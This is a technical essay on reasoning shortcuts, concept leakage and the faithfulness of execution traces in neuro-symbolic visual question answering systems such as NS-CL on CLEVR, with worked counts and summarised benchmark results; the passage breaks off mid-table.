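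A small example uses images of two handwritten bits and asks whether the bits differ. There are four possible pairs, and a map sends each pair to one of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. The answer is "no" for both (0,0) and (1,1), so a map can send each of these to either one without changing the answer. The same is true of (0,1) and (1,0), where the answer is "yes". This gives 2² × 2² = 16 maps that fit, of which 15 are shortcuts.

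The formula counts only maps that always turn the same true concepts into the same predictions. A system can also mix several maps, for example by giving "red light" and "pedestrian" half the probability each. For systems based on probabilistic logic, Marconato and colleagues report that all such mixtures consist of shortcuts that the formula already counts, so if the count is zero, no such mixtures exist either. If the count is high, training may still avoid a shortcut, but correct answers don't guarantee that it will.

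### Eight colours and 40,320 ways to name them

Suppose a VQA system looks at one object at a time and gives it one of CLEVR's eight colour names, and all its training questions have the form "Are these two objects the same colour?" It will answer correctly as long as it names each colour consistently and never uses the same name for two colours. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to do this, and only one gives every colour its correct name. With any of the others, the system would still answer every training question correctly while calling at least two colours by the wrong names.

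In NS-CL, same-colour questions would leave even more open. They don't use the embedding of "red", so it could be anywhere in the colour space.

If the questions also include "How many red objects are there?", for scenes with objects of all colours, the system has to call only red objects "red". That leaves 7! = 5,040 ways to name the other seven colours. A similar question about a second colour leaves 720, and once seven colours have appeared in such questions, only one name remains for the eighth. Questions such as "What color is the cube?" also restrict the names, because their answers are colour names.

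The same-colour questions still help because they keep the system from merging colours. Without these comparisons, if "red" were the only colour the questions named, the system could merge green with blue or label everything that isn't red "gray". That would leave 7⁷ = 823,543 possible maps.

### Which shortcuts CLEVR's questions exclude

CLEVR's questions name all 15 object concepts and ask for colours, shapes, sizes and materials. In standard scenes, where these properties combine freely, swapping any two of the names would produce wrong answers. Swapping "left" and "right" would too, even though neither word is ever an answer. For example, if there is one cube on each side of a sphere and the cubes differ in colour, the model would answer "What color is the cube left of the sphere?" with the colour of the wrong cube. NS-CL's parser can't cancel the swap by translating "left" as "right",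 because it copies concept words from the question.

The answers to CLEVR questions cannot reveal whether a system has mixed up whole objects. If it swapped the full descriptions of the sphere and the cube, including their positions, between their rows in the object table, every answer would stay the same because questions identify objects by description, never by row. The architecture makes such a swap unlikely because it computes each row mainly from that object's own part of the image.

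NS-CL's accuracy of about 99% on object properties fits this analysis. The count is very different for CoGenT's split A, which contains only 16 of the 24 combinations of eight colours and three shapes. To answer every training question correctly, a system must describe those 16 correctly, but it can describe each of the eight missing ones in any of 24 ways. That makes 24⁸, or about 110 billion, maps. One of them is correct, and another is the rule that distinguishes cubes from cylinders by colour. Under the definition, the wrong maps are shortcuts even though they get every concept right in training.

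Labels for the objects in split A don't reduce this number. The 2018 scene parser was trained on fully labelled images and still learned the colour rule. Only the correct map would remain if the predicted shape could depend only on the true shape, and the predicted colour only on the true colour, because every shape and every colour occurs in split A. NS-CL's separate attribute operators don't impose this limit, since they all receive the same features, which include colour. The gray-scale shape network that Yi and colleagues used comes much closer to imposing it.

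### Right answers with wrong concepts

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of tasks known to allow shortcuts, so that researchers can study them in practice. The tasks involve logical formulas, geometric patterns, traffic scenes and sums of handwritten digits. For most tasks, researchers can generate test images with combinations that never occurred in training.

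The CLE4EVR task has CLEVR-like scenes with objects in ten shapes and ten colours. By default, the system must say whether at least two objects share both colour and shape. Bortolotti and colleagues write that if all colours and shapes occur in training, the only remaining shortcuts attribute one object's properties to another. They mention that a system may mistake blue cones for red pyramids and vice versa, but only as a result of combinations missing from training.

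This seems too optimistic. Like the same-colour question, the default rule only compares objects, so a system that took every blue cone for a red pyramid and every red pyramid for a blue cone would still answer correctly, even if the training scenes contained every combination of colour and shape. There are 100 such combinations, and any of the 100! ways to rename them one-to-one fits the rule.

Rsbench has two main measures of concept quality. The F1 score for "red" is high only if most of the objects the system calls red are red and it also finds most of the red ones, and the suite averages this score over the concepts. Collapse measures how many of the available concepts the system leaves unused:

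collapse = 1 − p / m

Here m is the number of concepts and p is the number the system ever predicts. If it reads the ten digits using only four labels, its collapse is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. All 40,319 wrong colour namings have a collapse of zero, so a low value doesn't show that the names are right.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested several kinds of model on three of the tasks. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks both reason with given rules, the former using probabilistic logic and the latter fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth. They had no concept labels. The concept bottleneck model had labels for some concepts and learned how to get from concepts to answers. These are averages over ten runs:

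| Task | Model | F1, answers | F1, concepts | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two digits | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| | Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Patterns of shapes and colours | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| | Concept bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Simulated traffic | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
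| | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| | Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The top row shows the clearest shortcut. DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right, but it read individual digits no better than random guessing, which would score about 0.10. Each training pair contained either two even or two odd digits, which allowed wrong readings that still added up correctly.

In the traffic task, the researchers then changed the rules so that the vehicle could cross red lights in an emergency. DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 0.80 to 0.62. Poor concepts can't fully explain such losses. A model built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions, had a concept score of only 0.43, but its answer score fell by just 0.09. However, its concept score came from a method applied after training, which may have underestimated what the model could distinguish.

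Rsbench can also count shortcuts before anyone trains a model. Its program, countrss, writes the condition on α as a logical formula and counts its solutions. For three bits and a training set with all combinations, it finds 6 maps for "all three bits are 1" and 24 for the three-bit version of "the bits differ". Both numbers apparently include the correct map. The three bits can be reordered in six ways without changing either answer. Flipping none or any two of them also leaves the second answer unchanged, which gives 6 × 4 = 24. With only one training example, the second count rises to 192.

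### Extra answers, labels and reconstruction

Marconato and colleagues also use a very small training set to explain the remedies. It has two sums of handwritten digits, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the system reads each digit separately. It could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and both sums would be right. There are ten ordered pairs of digits that add up to 9 and six that add up to 5, so 60 readings fit. Counting the readings that survive shows how much each remedy achieves here:

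| Added to the two sums | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Reconstruction of the images | 36 |
| Whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The label "5" for the 5 | 6 |
| The product of the two digits | 4 |
| The sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Reconstruction means training a second network to redraw the image from the predicted concepts. If the system reads both the 2 and the 5 as a 4, the second network can't determine which digit to draw, and training penalizes that reading for the resulting drawing errors. But if the system always reads a 5 as a 6, the second network learns to draw a 5 whenever it receives a "6". Reconstruction therefore excludes readings that merge digits but not those that permute them, so it wouldn't remove any of the 40,320 colour namings. Even merged concepts can avoid the penalty if concept leakage lets the second network tell the images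 apart.

Training on several tasks at once works because a map has to give the right answers to all of them. The choice of tasks matters, as the rows for comparison and multiplication show. Sums and products together don't exclude a system that swaps 4 with 5, because order doesn't matter in either and the system still gets 9 and 20. Marconato and colleagues overlook this when they state that the two tasks leave only the intended reading. Adding the comparison would exclude the swaps. CLEVR's mixture of counting, comparing and querying has a similar effect, but for a new domain it may be hard to tell which questions are enough, and someone has to supply answers to all of them.

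Concept labels are the most direct remedy, because they let training penalise a wrong concept even when the answer is right. In the rsbench experiment with digits, the concept bottleneck model had 100 labelled examples, covering only the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9. It reached a concept score of 0.44, compared with 0.06 for DeepProbLog. The two models also reason differently, so labels may not explain the whole gap.

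In the worst case, labels have to cover every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can treat an unlabelled combination differently from the rest. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations. Large pretrained models could provide labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models sometimes get even basic concepts wrong.

### Describing one object at a time

The colour example assumed that the system describes each object separately and in the same way. If it could describe two objects jointly, it could misread each pair of colours independently of the other pairs. There are 64 ordered pairs of colours, of which eight match and 56 don't. A group of M pairs with the same answer can be mapped to itself in M^M ways, so the same-colour questions would allow 8⁸ × 56⁵⁶ maps, or about 10¹⁰⁵. Separate processing reduces this to 40,320. In the two-bit example,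 it reduces the number of shortcuts from 15 to one, which reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

Marconato and colleagues describe a test, from 2023 work by Kaifu Wang and others, for whether separate processing is enough. The test assumes that all the inputs show the same concept and checks whether different concepts then lead to different answers. Adding two equal digits gives a different sum for each digit, from 0 for two 0s to 18 for two 9s, so a system that gets all these sums right must read the digits correctly. The same-colour question fails the test because the answer is "yes" for both two red objects and two green ones. Digit addition passes only if pairs of equal digits occur in training. In the tiny training set above they don't, and 59 shortcuts remain.

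Both main VQA systems process images object by object, which is an advantage over networks that process the image as a whole. But working object by object doesn't separate the properties within an object.

### Disagreement between several systems

If concept labels are unavailable, one can train several systems on the same answers and compare their concepts. When many shortcuts exist, the systems will probably end up with different ones. A 2024 method called BEARS uses this to make a model uncertain about the concepts that its training leaves open. The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the systems' average prediction:

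H = −Σ_c p(c) log₂ p(c)

Suppose four systems have learned only from same-colour questions, and each classifies the same red object with full confidence, one as red, one as green, one as blue and one as cyan. Averaging their predictions gives each colour a probability of 0.25, and the entropy is 2 bits. If questions about red objects had fixed the meaning of "red", all four would agree and the entropy would be 0. A user could then see that "red" is reliable and the other colours are not.

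This remedy only gives a warning, and the systems can also agree on the wrong concept. On split A, several networks might well all learn the colour rule, and their agreement would look like evidence that their concept of "cube" is correct. Marconato and colleagues also point out that agreement doesn't prove that there are no shortcuts.

### One labelled example per concept

A prototype is the average position, in a network's vector space, of a few labelled examples of a concept. The closer an object's vector is to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes:

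Pr[c] = exp(−d_c²) / Σ_k exp(−d_k²)

Here d_c is the distance to the prototype of concept c. If "cube" and "cylinder" are the only shapes, and an object's squared distances to their prototypes are 1 and 3, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Andolfi and Giunchiglia combined prototypes with neuro-symbolic training in 2025 and, according to Marconato and colleagues, proved that one labelled example per concept can exclude as many shortcuts as full labelling, provided the concepts form separate clusters in the vector space.

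Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, developed this into a method called Soft-PNet. For each training answer, it considers combinations of concepts that would explain the answer, such as 1 + 9, 2 + 8 and 3 + 7 for a sum of 10. It gives more weight to combinations that match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the weighted average. They compared it with Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method and with an older one that searches the same combinations without prototypes. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over ten runs:

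| Method | Digits in sums | Sums | Digits in Sudoku | Sudoku boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without prototypes | 27.3 | 5.1 | 31.8 | 75.8 |
| Andolfi and Giunchiglia | 85.4 | 73.8 | 98.8 | 91.2 |
| Soft-PNet | 96.4 | 93.0 | 98.6 | 89.8 |

The Sudoku task comes close to testing the colour example in practice. The system must decide whether a 4 × 4 board of handwritten digits is valid. Validity depends only on which digits are equal, so any of the 4! = 24 ways to rename the four digits leaves every answer unchanged. A random renaming gets one digit in four right on average, and the method without prototypes identified 31.8% of digits correctly. With one labelled image for each digit, accuracy on digits rose to almost 99%.

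On the addition task, the method without prototypes did poorly at both recognizing digits and predicting sums. The test pairs combined an even digit with an odd one, which no training pair did, so misread digits no longer added up to the right sum. Results for the older prototype method varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for digits. Galván-López and colleagues attribute this to some runs still ending in shortcuts.

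The paper also tests Soft-PNet with parts removed to find out which ones matter for Sudoku. It describes removing the prototypes as the most damaging change, but in its figures, accuracy on digits fell to 90.0% without prototypes and to 73.0% when the method kept only one candidate combination instead of several. Answers about whether a Sudoku grid is valid can't determine which digit is which, so the version without prototypes, which still reads 90% of digits correctly, must have learned their names from another source, perhaps labelled images used elsewhere in training.

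Prototypes might not solve the problem of split A. If the labelled cube is gray and the labelled cylinder is red, a red cube has the shape of the first and the colour of the second. Which prototype it is closer to depends on what the network has learned to treat as similar, and that is what went wrong on split A. The guarantee for prototypes assumes that the clusters already match the intended concepts.

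There is also little evidence about how well these remedies work on scenes like CLEVR's. Marconato and colleagues review ten remedies but list results on a CLEVR-based task for only two, concept labels and prototypes.

### Protecting the concepts that serve as evidence

Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) found another way that rules can make learned concepts worse in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*. They trained a network to recognise agents, walls and other things in simple grid games. The network learned from the rules of the game and a few facts about each whole episode, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal, without labels for individual concepts. One rule is that if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, there must be a wall to its right.

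In fuzzy logic with products, the degree of truth of "if a, then b" is 1 − a + ab. Suppose the network gives the condition (the agent tried to move right and didn't) a value of 0.9 and the wall a value of 0.2. The rule is then true to degree 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28. Training can increase this by raising the value for the wall, as intended, or by lowering the value for the agent. If the network never detects an agent anywhere, the rule is always true to degree 1.

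Andreoni and colleagues prevent this by blocking the gradient that would change the condition, so that the rule can only change what the network predicts about the wall. In ablations, they removed this block and, separately, a term that keeps the network's predictions from becoming certain too early. Both versions recognised the concepts poorly, and Andreoni and colleagues attribute this to training getting stuck in local minima.

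A network that never detects an agent isn't taking a reasoning shortcut, because it gets other training facts wrong, such as whether the agent reached the goal. The block helps training find a good solution when only that solution fits the rules and facts, but it doesn't help when several solutions fit equally well. The games came with complete rules, and the researchers expect that shortcuts may return with weaker ones. Mao and colleagues did something similar in NS-CL's curriculum when they froze the operators and the embeddings for colour and shape while the system learned relations, so that an error about "left" couldn't change what "cube" meant.

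The type of logic also mattered. The network recognised nearly all the concepts when the logic used products, but failed with every amount of training data when it used minimum and maximum instead. NS-CL also uses the minimum in its filters and still learned its concepts, so this choice doesn't always prevent learning.

### Is weak data to blame?

A defender of neuro-symbolic systems might blame shortcuts on weak data rather than on the architecture, since two extra sums can remove 59 shortcuts. The theory gives this view some support. Marconato and colleagues show that, for a given rule, training set and range of learnable maps, all the main types of neuro-symbolic predictor have the same shortcuts of the kind the formula counts, so exchanging one form of logic for another doesn't remove them.

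The problem in these examples can persist even when the data is plentiful and accurate. The driving system could train on every possible combination of pedestrians and lights, with perfect answers, and still confuse the two. To tell them apart, it would need questions whose answers change when the two concepts are swapped.

The architecture also matters when the data stays the same. Processing two bits separately leaves one shortcut instead of 15. On CoGenT, the gray-scale shape network removed most of the errors on split B without training on images from that split. In the grid games, an earlier neuro-symbolic system learned only some of the concepts when Andreoni and colleagues gave it the same rules and labels as their own system. Bad local minima may explain part of that last difference, but the other two differences come from limiting what the networks can learn.

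An end-to-end network trained only on same-colour questions couldn't learn which colour is called "red" either, but it wouldn't print the word "red" in an execution trace. A neuro-symbolic system does, because its programmers chose the names before training, and a reader will naturally take "red" to mean red. Before relying on such a name, one can check whether swapping it with another would have changed any training answers.

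## Does the execution trace show how the answer was reached?

Even if every name in a trace is accurate, so that "cube" means cube, the program may be a wrong translation of the question, or one of its steps may pick out the wrong object. The answer can still be right in either case.

### Wrong programs with right answers

In an appendix, Mao and colleagues give two programs that can lead to the same red object:

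```
Filter(red, Relate(left, Filter(sphere, Scene)))
Filter(red, Relate(left, Filter(cube, Scene)))
```

If the question is about the red thing left of the sphere, the second program is wrong, but it finds the same object as the first when a sphere and a cube both stand to the right of the only red object. A program that gets the right answer only by luck is called spurious. NS-CL's parser can only use concept words from the question, so it could propose the second program only if the question mentioned a cube, as in "Is the red thing left of the sphere the same size as the cube?"

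Other programs differ without either being wrong. To find out whether the cube and the sphere have the same colour, a program can compare the two objects directly, or it can collect everything that has the cube's colour and check whether this includes a sphere. Mao and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, and a reader could accept either trace. (With two spheres in the scene, the first program would stop and the second would still answer.)

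A single scene can't expose a spurious program, because training checks only the answer. But the parser sees the question and not the image, so it has to give a program the same probability in every scene. Suppose that for one type of question the intended program is always right, a spurious one is right in 30% of scenes, and the parser chooses between these two. A simple method would treat every program that answers correctly as a correct translation. If p is the probability of the intended program, the average penalty is then

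−log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 1/1.3 = 0.77, so the spurious program would keep a probability of 23% however many scenes the training included. Mao and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each program's penalty by its current probability:

penalty = Σ Pr[program] × (−log Pr[program])

The sum covers the programs that answer correctly. When training calculates the gradient, it treats the first factor, Pr[program], as a constant. Differentiating the logarithm divides by Pr[program], which cancels this factor, so training increases the total probability of the programs that answer correctly. In the example, the average total is p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1, so training removes the spurious program. This works only if the spurious program fails in some training scenes. Training would not remove a wrong program that gave the right answer in all of them, much as it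 does not remove a reasoning shortcut.

NS-CL's programs gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time when run on true scene descriptions. This check can miss programs that reach the right answer by the wrong steps, but probably not many. If 5% of the programs were wrong, they would have to give the right answer by luck more than 98% of the time to keep the error rate below 0.1%. A program could do this if it left out a filter that almost never changes the answer, but most other mistakes would cause more wrong answers than that.

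Yi and colleagues compared the programs each system produced with CLEVR's correct ones. Their 2018 system recovered 88% of the correct programs after training on 500 annotated programs, and nearly all after training on 9,000. IEP, the module network from 2017, recovered about half after training on 9,000. Yi and colleagues observed that IEP often produced a long, wrong program that led to the correct answer.

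IEP's trainable modules may explain this. If its program generator keeps producing the same wrong sequence for a type of question, the modules can adapt until that sequence gives the right answers. In the 2018 system, `count` always counts objects, so a wrong program gives the right answer only when the scene happens to allow it.

The 88% still seems low for a system that answered 99.8% of questions correctly with only 270 annotated programs. If both figures describe equally well-trained versions, about one correct answer in eight came with a program that didn't match CLEVR's. Some mismatches may be harmless, such as two filters in a different order, but answer accuracy alone would not have revealed any of them.

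### Right programs with wrong intermediate results

NS-CL answered one question about a photograph correctly even though it had selected a dish instead of the cake. Mao and colleagues don't report how often NS-CL selects the wrong object but still answers correctly.

Subramanian and colleagues measured whether the execution trace of a neural module network shows how it reached its answer. They used sentences and pairs of photographs from the NLVR2 dataset. An object detector proposes boxes, a pretrained network called LXMERT encodes them together with the sentence, and each module gives every box a probability. Experts drew the correct boxes for each step of 536 examples. A module's choice of box counted as correct if the module gave the box a probability above 0.5 and the box overlapped enough with one the experts had drawn.

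Each module's boxes were scored with F1, which rsbench also uses for concepts. The highest possible average was 0.89 instead of 1 because the detector doesn't propose a suitable box for every object.

Subramanian and colleagues compared three ways of counting. The flexible module is a small network that receives the boxes' visual features, weighted by their probabilities. The second simply adds up the probabilities. The third, called graph-count, has fewer than 300 trainable numbers and learns to ignore overlapping and improbable boxes. These are some of the results:

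| Version | Accuracy on sentences (%) | F1, all modules | F1, "find" | F1, "filter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible count | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sum of probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Graph-count | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Graph-count, "find" and "filter" pretrained | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| The same, with each module's words isolated | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

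The most accurate of these networks had the least meaningful intermediate results. In one of its examples, "count" correctly returned three, although "find" had given most of the boxes meaningless probabilities. The flexible "count" module has access to what the boxes look like, so it can do part of the searching itself, and training then does little to make "find" learn its own task. When "count" is a plain sum, it lacks this access, so training can correct a wrong number only by changing which boxes the earlier modules select.

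The last two rows address other causes. For pretraining, the researchers used questions such as "Are there any red cars?" about photographs with labelled objects. They isolated the words because LXMERT mixes each word with its context. In a sentence about llamas eating, "find[llamas]" selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because the context had narrowed "llamas" to llamas that were eating. With the other words hidden, it selected the llamas.

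NS-CL's `Count` is the same sum of probabilities, so the first two rows roughly show how much a fixed executor contributes. Replacing one trained module with a fixed formula raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.28 and lowered accuracy by about three points. The remaining gap to 0.89 comes from modules that still had to learn what to look for. NS-CL also fixes the arithmetic of filters and relations, so its concepts are the main possible source of error during execution. They were about 99% accurate for object properties on CLEVR, but NLVR2's photographs are much harder, so the difference isn't all due to the executor.

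Averages also hide large differences between concepts. "Find[dogs]" scored 0.71, "barbell" 0.29 and "safety pin" 0.05. A reader who had checked a few traces about dogs would trust traces about safety pins too much.

Subramanian and colleagues ran similar tests on questions about written passages. They gave each module a penalty for how far its output was from the correct words, so lower is better. One of their networks could bypass the other modules and extract an answer directly. Removing this option improved the penalty from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. In another version, they removed the modules for sorting and comparing. To find the longest touchdown, "find[touchdown]" then had to select only the longest one instead of every touchdown. Fixed executors can have the same problem. If the programmers leave out an operation that the questions need, a learned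 concept may take over its function.

Making the steps more meaningful didn't always reduce accuracy. On written passages, training the modules on their own outputs lowered the penalty from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. It also raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when the network was trained on questions about maximums and tested on questions about minimums. On photographs, however, the least faithful network tended to generalise best to longer programs and new combinations of modules, so accuracy on unfamiliar questions is not a reliable sign that the steps mean what they should.

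### What a value between 0 and 1 can hide

Suppose a scene has three objects and NS-CL gives each of them a probability of one third for "red". With a cut-off of 0.5, none of them is red. The executor nevertheless gives these results:

| Question | With probabilities | With rounded values |
|---|---|---|
| How many red objects are there? | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 0 |
| Is there a red object? | largest value is 1/3, so no | no |

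If the system gave each of three objects a one-third probability of being red, it would count one red object but also answer that there are none. If exactly one of the three is red, the count is correct, but the trace doesn't show which object is red. Subramanian and colleagues mention the same problem with 20 boxes at 5% each, which also add up to 1, as one reason they tried graph-count. Training on this counting question alone would not correct the three probabilities, because their total is already right. Training on a question about the shape of the red object could, since the executor would give each of the three objects equal weight.

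Values like these can also carry information that has nothing to do with the concept's name. Most of the evidence for this concept leakage comes from concept bottleneck models, which predict an image's label from named concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained one to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed all the 4s and 5s from the images, so neither concept was ever true and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

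The concept network was trained first, without reference to odd and even, so the odd-even task did not cause it to store extra information. The information came from the probabilities themselves, which depend on how far an image is from the boundary between 4s and other digits. For example, the network is likely to give a 9 a higher probability for "is a 4" than it gives a 0. The probabilities for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone distinguished odd from even 86% of the time.

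In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to decide whether at least two of three hidden numbers, x, y and z, were positive. The model had concepts for x and y but none for z. The true values of these two concepts settle the answer when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the model can only guess, so the best possible accuracy from the true values is 75%. (The paper puts the maximum at about 83%, but a network trained on the true values reached 75%.) Training the concepts and the classifier together gave an accuracy above 90%.

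Information about the missing number, z, must have been encoded in the values for the other two. For instance, the model could give "x is positive" a value of 0.95 when z is also positive and 0.75 when it isn't. A person would read both as "yes", but the classifier could use the difference. Changing either value to 1 would erase that information.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from medicine. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a tissue sample, such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts don't cover, so the model may learn to store that information in the value for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated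 to the grade.

NS-CL is less exposed to this because its executor doesn't learn. A concept bottleneck model has a trained classifier, which can learn that 0.95 and 0.75 mean different things. NS-CL's executor can only take minimums, maximums, sums and weighted averages, by rules fixed before training. Training could still adjust the concept values until the sums give the correct answers, as in the example with three red objects, but no later component can learn to decode extra information from those values.

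### What rounding repairs

If someone rounds NS-CL's values to true or false after training, each step returns a definite list of objects, and the final count is the length of the last list. In the example with three possibly red objects, the system would answer 0. That answer may be wrong, but a person could find the reason for it in the trace.

Rounding concept probabilities removes the kind of leakage found in Mahinpei and colleagues' first experiment. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes tests on two artificial datasets whose concepts are unrelated to the answer by design. A model using probabilities was highly accurate on both, which could only be due to leakage. With rounded concepts, its accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected without leakage.

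Does rounding remove all leakage? Parisini and colleagues write that it does, by definition, if the concepts were also trained separately from the task. They define leakage as information in a learned concept beyond what the true labels contain, either about the answer or about other concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues are more cautious because of a test with meaningless concepts. They divided the space of digit images at random many times and treated each division as a yes-or-no concept. They then trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones using only these concepts, with 50% as the chance level:

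| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values (%) | Accuracy with probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

Yes-or-no values carried less information than probabilities, but still a good deal. For example, a random division may put most of the 1s on one side, and many such divisions together describe the image fairly well. By Parisini and colleagues' definition, this isn't leakage, because the information is already in the true labels of the random concepts, so the two papers are partly about different things.

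But even by that definition, rounded concepts can leak. In the balanced set of 1,000 objects from earlier, the true label "cube" contains no information about whether an object is brown, but the output of the "cube" concept that actually detects brown contains one bit, even after rounding. In a set where all the cubes are brown and all the cylinders gray, the true label also contains one bit about colour, so the measure would find no leakage.

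Rounding therefore makes it easier to follow how the steps lead to the answer, but it doesn't change what the concepts detect. The probabilistic version of the 2018 system does better than the original on Super-CLEVR, which suggests that rounding also discards useful uncertainty.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage can be a mistake, because lists of concepts are rarely complete outside the laboratory. If a dataset of animals has no label for "scales", a model restricted to the labelled concepts may not recognise reptiles accurately, whereas some leakage would let it use the missing information. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts, and proposes training for this by penalising wrong predictions made after all the concepts are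 set to their true values.

This is a reasonable case for tolerating leakage in classifiers, but it concerns accuracy and correction more than explanation. Getting the right label after someone corrects a model's concepts doesn't show that the original values explain the original prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that models without leakage can't fully explain their predictions either when concepts are missing. That doesn't seem right for a system with rounded values and a fixed executor. It may answer badly when information is missing, but its answer still follows from the facts it lists. CLEVR also offers little reason to accept leakage, because an object's four properties and its position cover everything the questions ask about.

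### Finding errors with a trace

The best example of a useful trace in Mao and colleagues' paper is a run that stopped because the system couldn't find the blue metal cylinder. It had classified the cylinder as small, blue and rubber. Only the material was wrong, so the error was in that classification, and the system had parsed the question correctly. Someone could change "rubber" to "metal" and rerun the program without changing the rules for the remaining steps.

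The system can also detect when a question has no single answer. When asked for the colour of "the big metal object" in a scene where more than one object matched, it stopped and reported an ambiguous reference. Yi and colleagues' system output a guess when its modules didn't fit together, so stopping is an improvement for anyone who wants to know why an answer is missing.

Both cases were detected because the number of matching objects was wrong. If the scene had contained a second blue cylinder that the system correctly recognised as metal, the first filter would have returned that one, and the run would have continued without a warning. The dish that replaced the cake went unnoticed because the system had one object to work with, and that object happened to lead to the right answer. The system can also raise a false alarm if it mistakes a big rubber object for metal, because a clear question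 about the big metal object will then look ambiguous. In one Minecraft scene, the detector missed a pig behind a tree, and a trace can't show the properties of an object that the system never found.

A person still has to check the trace against the picture, but the trace shows what to check. Checking whether one cylinder is metal is much easier than working out why a network with millions of weights answered "brown".

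Someone who finds the wrong entry in the trace may still not know what caused it. The trace shows that the run stopped because of the value "rubber", but not whether a shadow, a weak reflection or a neighbouring object led the network to choose that value. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a position paper based on workshop discussions, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write more generally that such explanations are faithful to the explicit symbolic computation but don't by themselves explain how the neural part produced its symbols. To explain that, they recommend separate methods that study the network's internal computation.

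The program is also a product of a neural network. A trace shows what `Filter(cube)` did, but not why the question parser chose it.

Marra and colleagues consider neuro-symbolic models interpretable by design only if the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. CLEVR's programs are short enough to meet the first condition easily, but the scene parser that learned to tell cubes by their colour failed the second.

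### Can people use the explanations?

The value of a trace also depends on what people do with it. According to Subramanian and colleagues, Ronghang Hu and others studied a module network in 2018 by asking people to rate how clear its reasoning was and testing whether they could detect its failures from the modules' outputs. The second test is more informative, because a trace can be clear and still misrepresent what a module does.

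A harder test would be to have people predict what the system will do after a change to the scene. Someone who had read the brown-detector's trace would wrongly expect its count of cubes to stay the same if a cylinder were painted brown. If the cubes were the only brown objects in every scene of the study, the same person would predict every count correctly and end up trusting the explanation.

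## What happens with natural images and pretrained models?

CLEVR's designers could list in advance everything a question might mention, but nobody can write a complete list for photographs. GQA, a set of 22 million questions about photographs of everyday scenes, has 1,878 possible answers.

The labels are also less complete. GQA comes with scene graphs, which list the objects in a photograph with their properties and relations. An annotator may not have recorded that a chair is wooden, so a test against these labels can mark a correct judgement as wrong. The questions people ask don't always fit a small set of operations either. To answer "Does this person have 20/20 vision?", from the 2015 VQA dataset, one has to notice a pair of glasses and know what they are for, which no sequence of filters and counts can do.

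In 2019 Mao and colleagues tested NS-CL on VQS, a set of questions about photographs, where it only matched simple baselines. It no longer had the large lead it had shown on CLEVR with little training data, so the main argument left for the design was its readable trace. One such trace showed that the model had taken its answer from a dish instead of a cake.

By 2025, Mao and colleagues were describing reliance on predefined operations and concepts as a limitation of much work in the field. Programs could instead use all of Python, but training has to pass errors back through every step, and loops and recursion make this much harder.

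### How much of a score comes from vision?

When a system answers a question about a photograph wrongly, it may have seen badly or reasoned badly. Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, separated the two with a system called ∇-FOL, which answers questions by evaluating formulas of first-order logic on probabilities. (They wrote that the systems of 2018 and 2019 had only been evaluated on CLEVR, which overlooks VQS and the Minecraft scenes.)

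For example, "Is there a chair to the left of all other objects?" becomes "there is an X such that X is a chair and, for every other Y, X is left of Y". A network called the visual oracle supplies the probability that an object is a chair, or that one object is left of another. The rest is fixed arithmetic:

| Part of the formula | What the system calculates |
|---|---|
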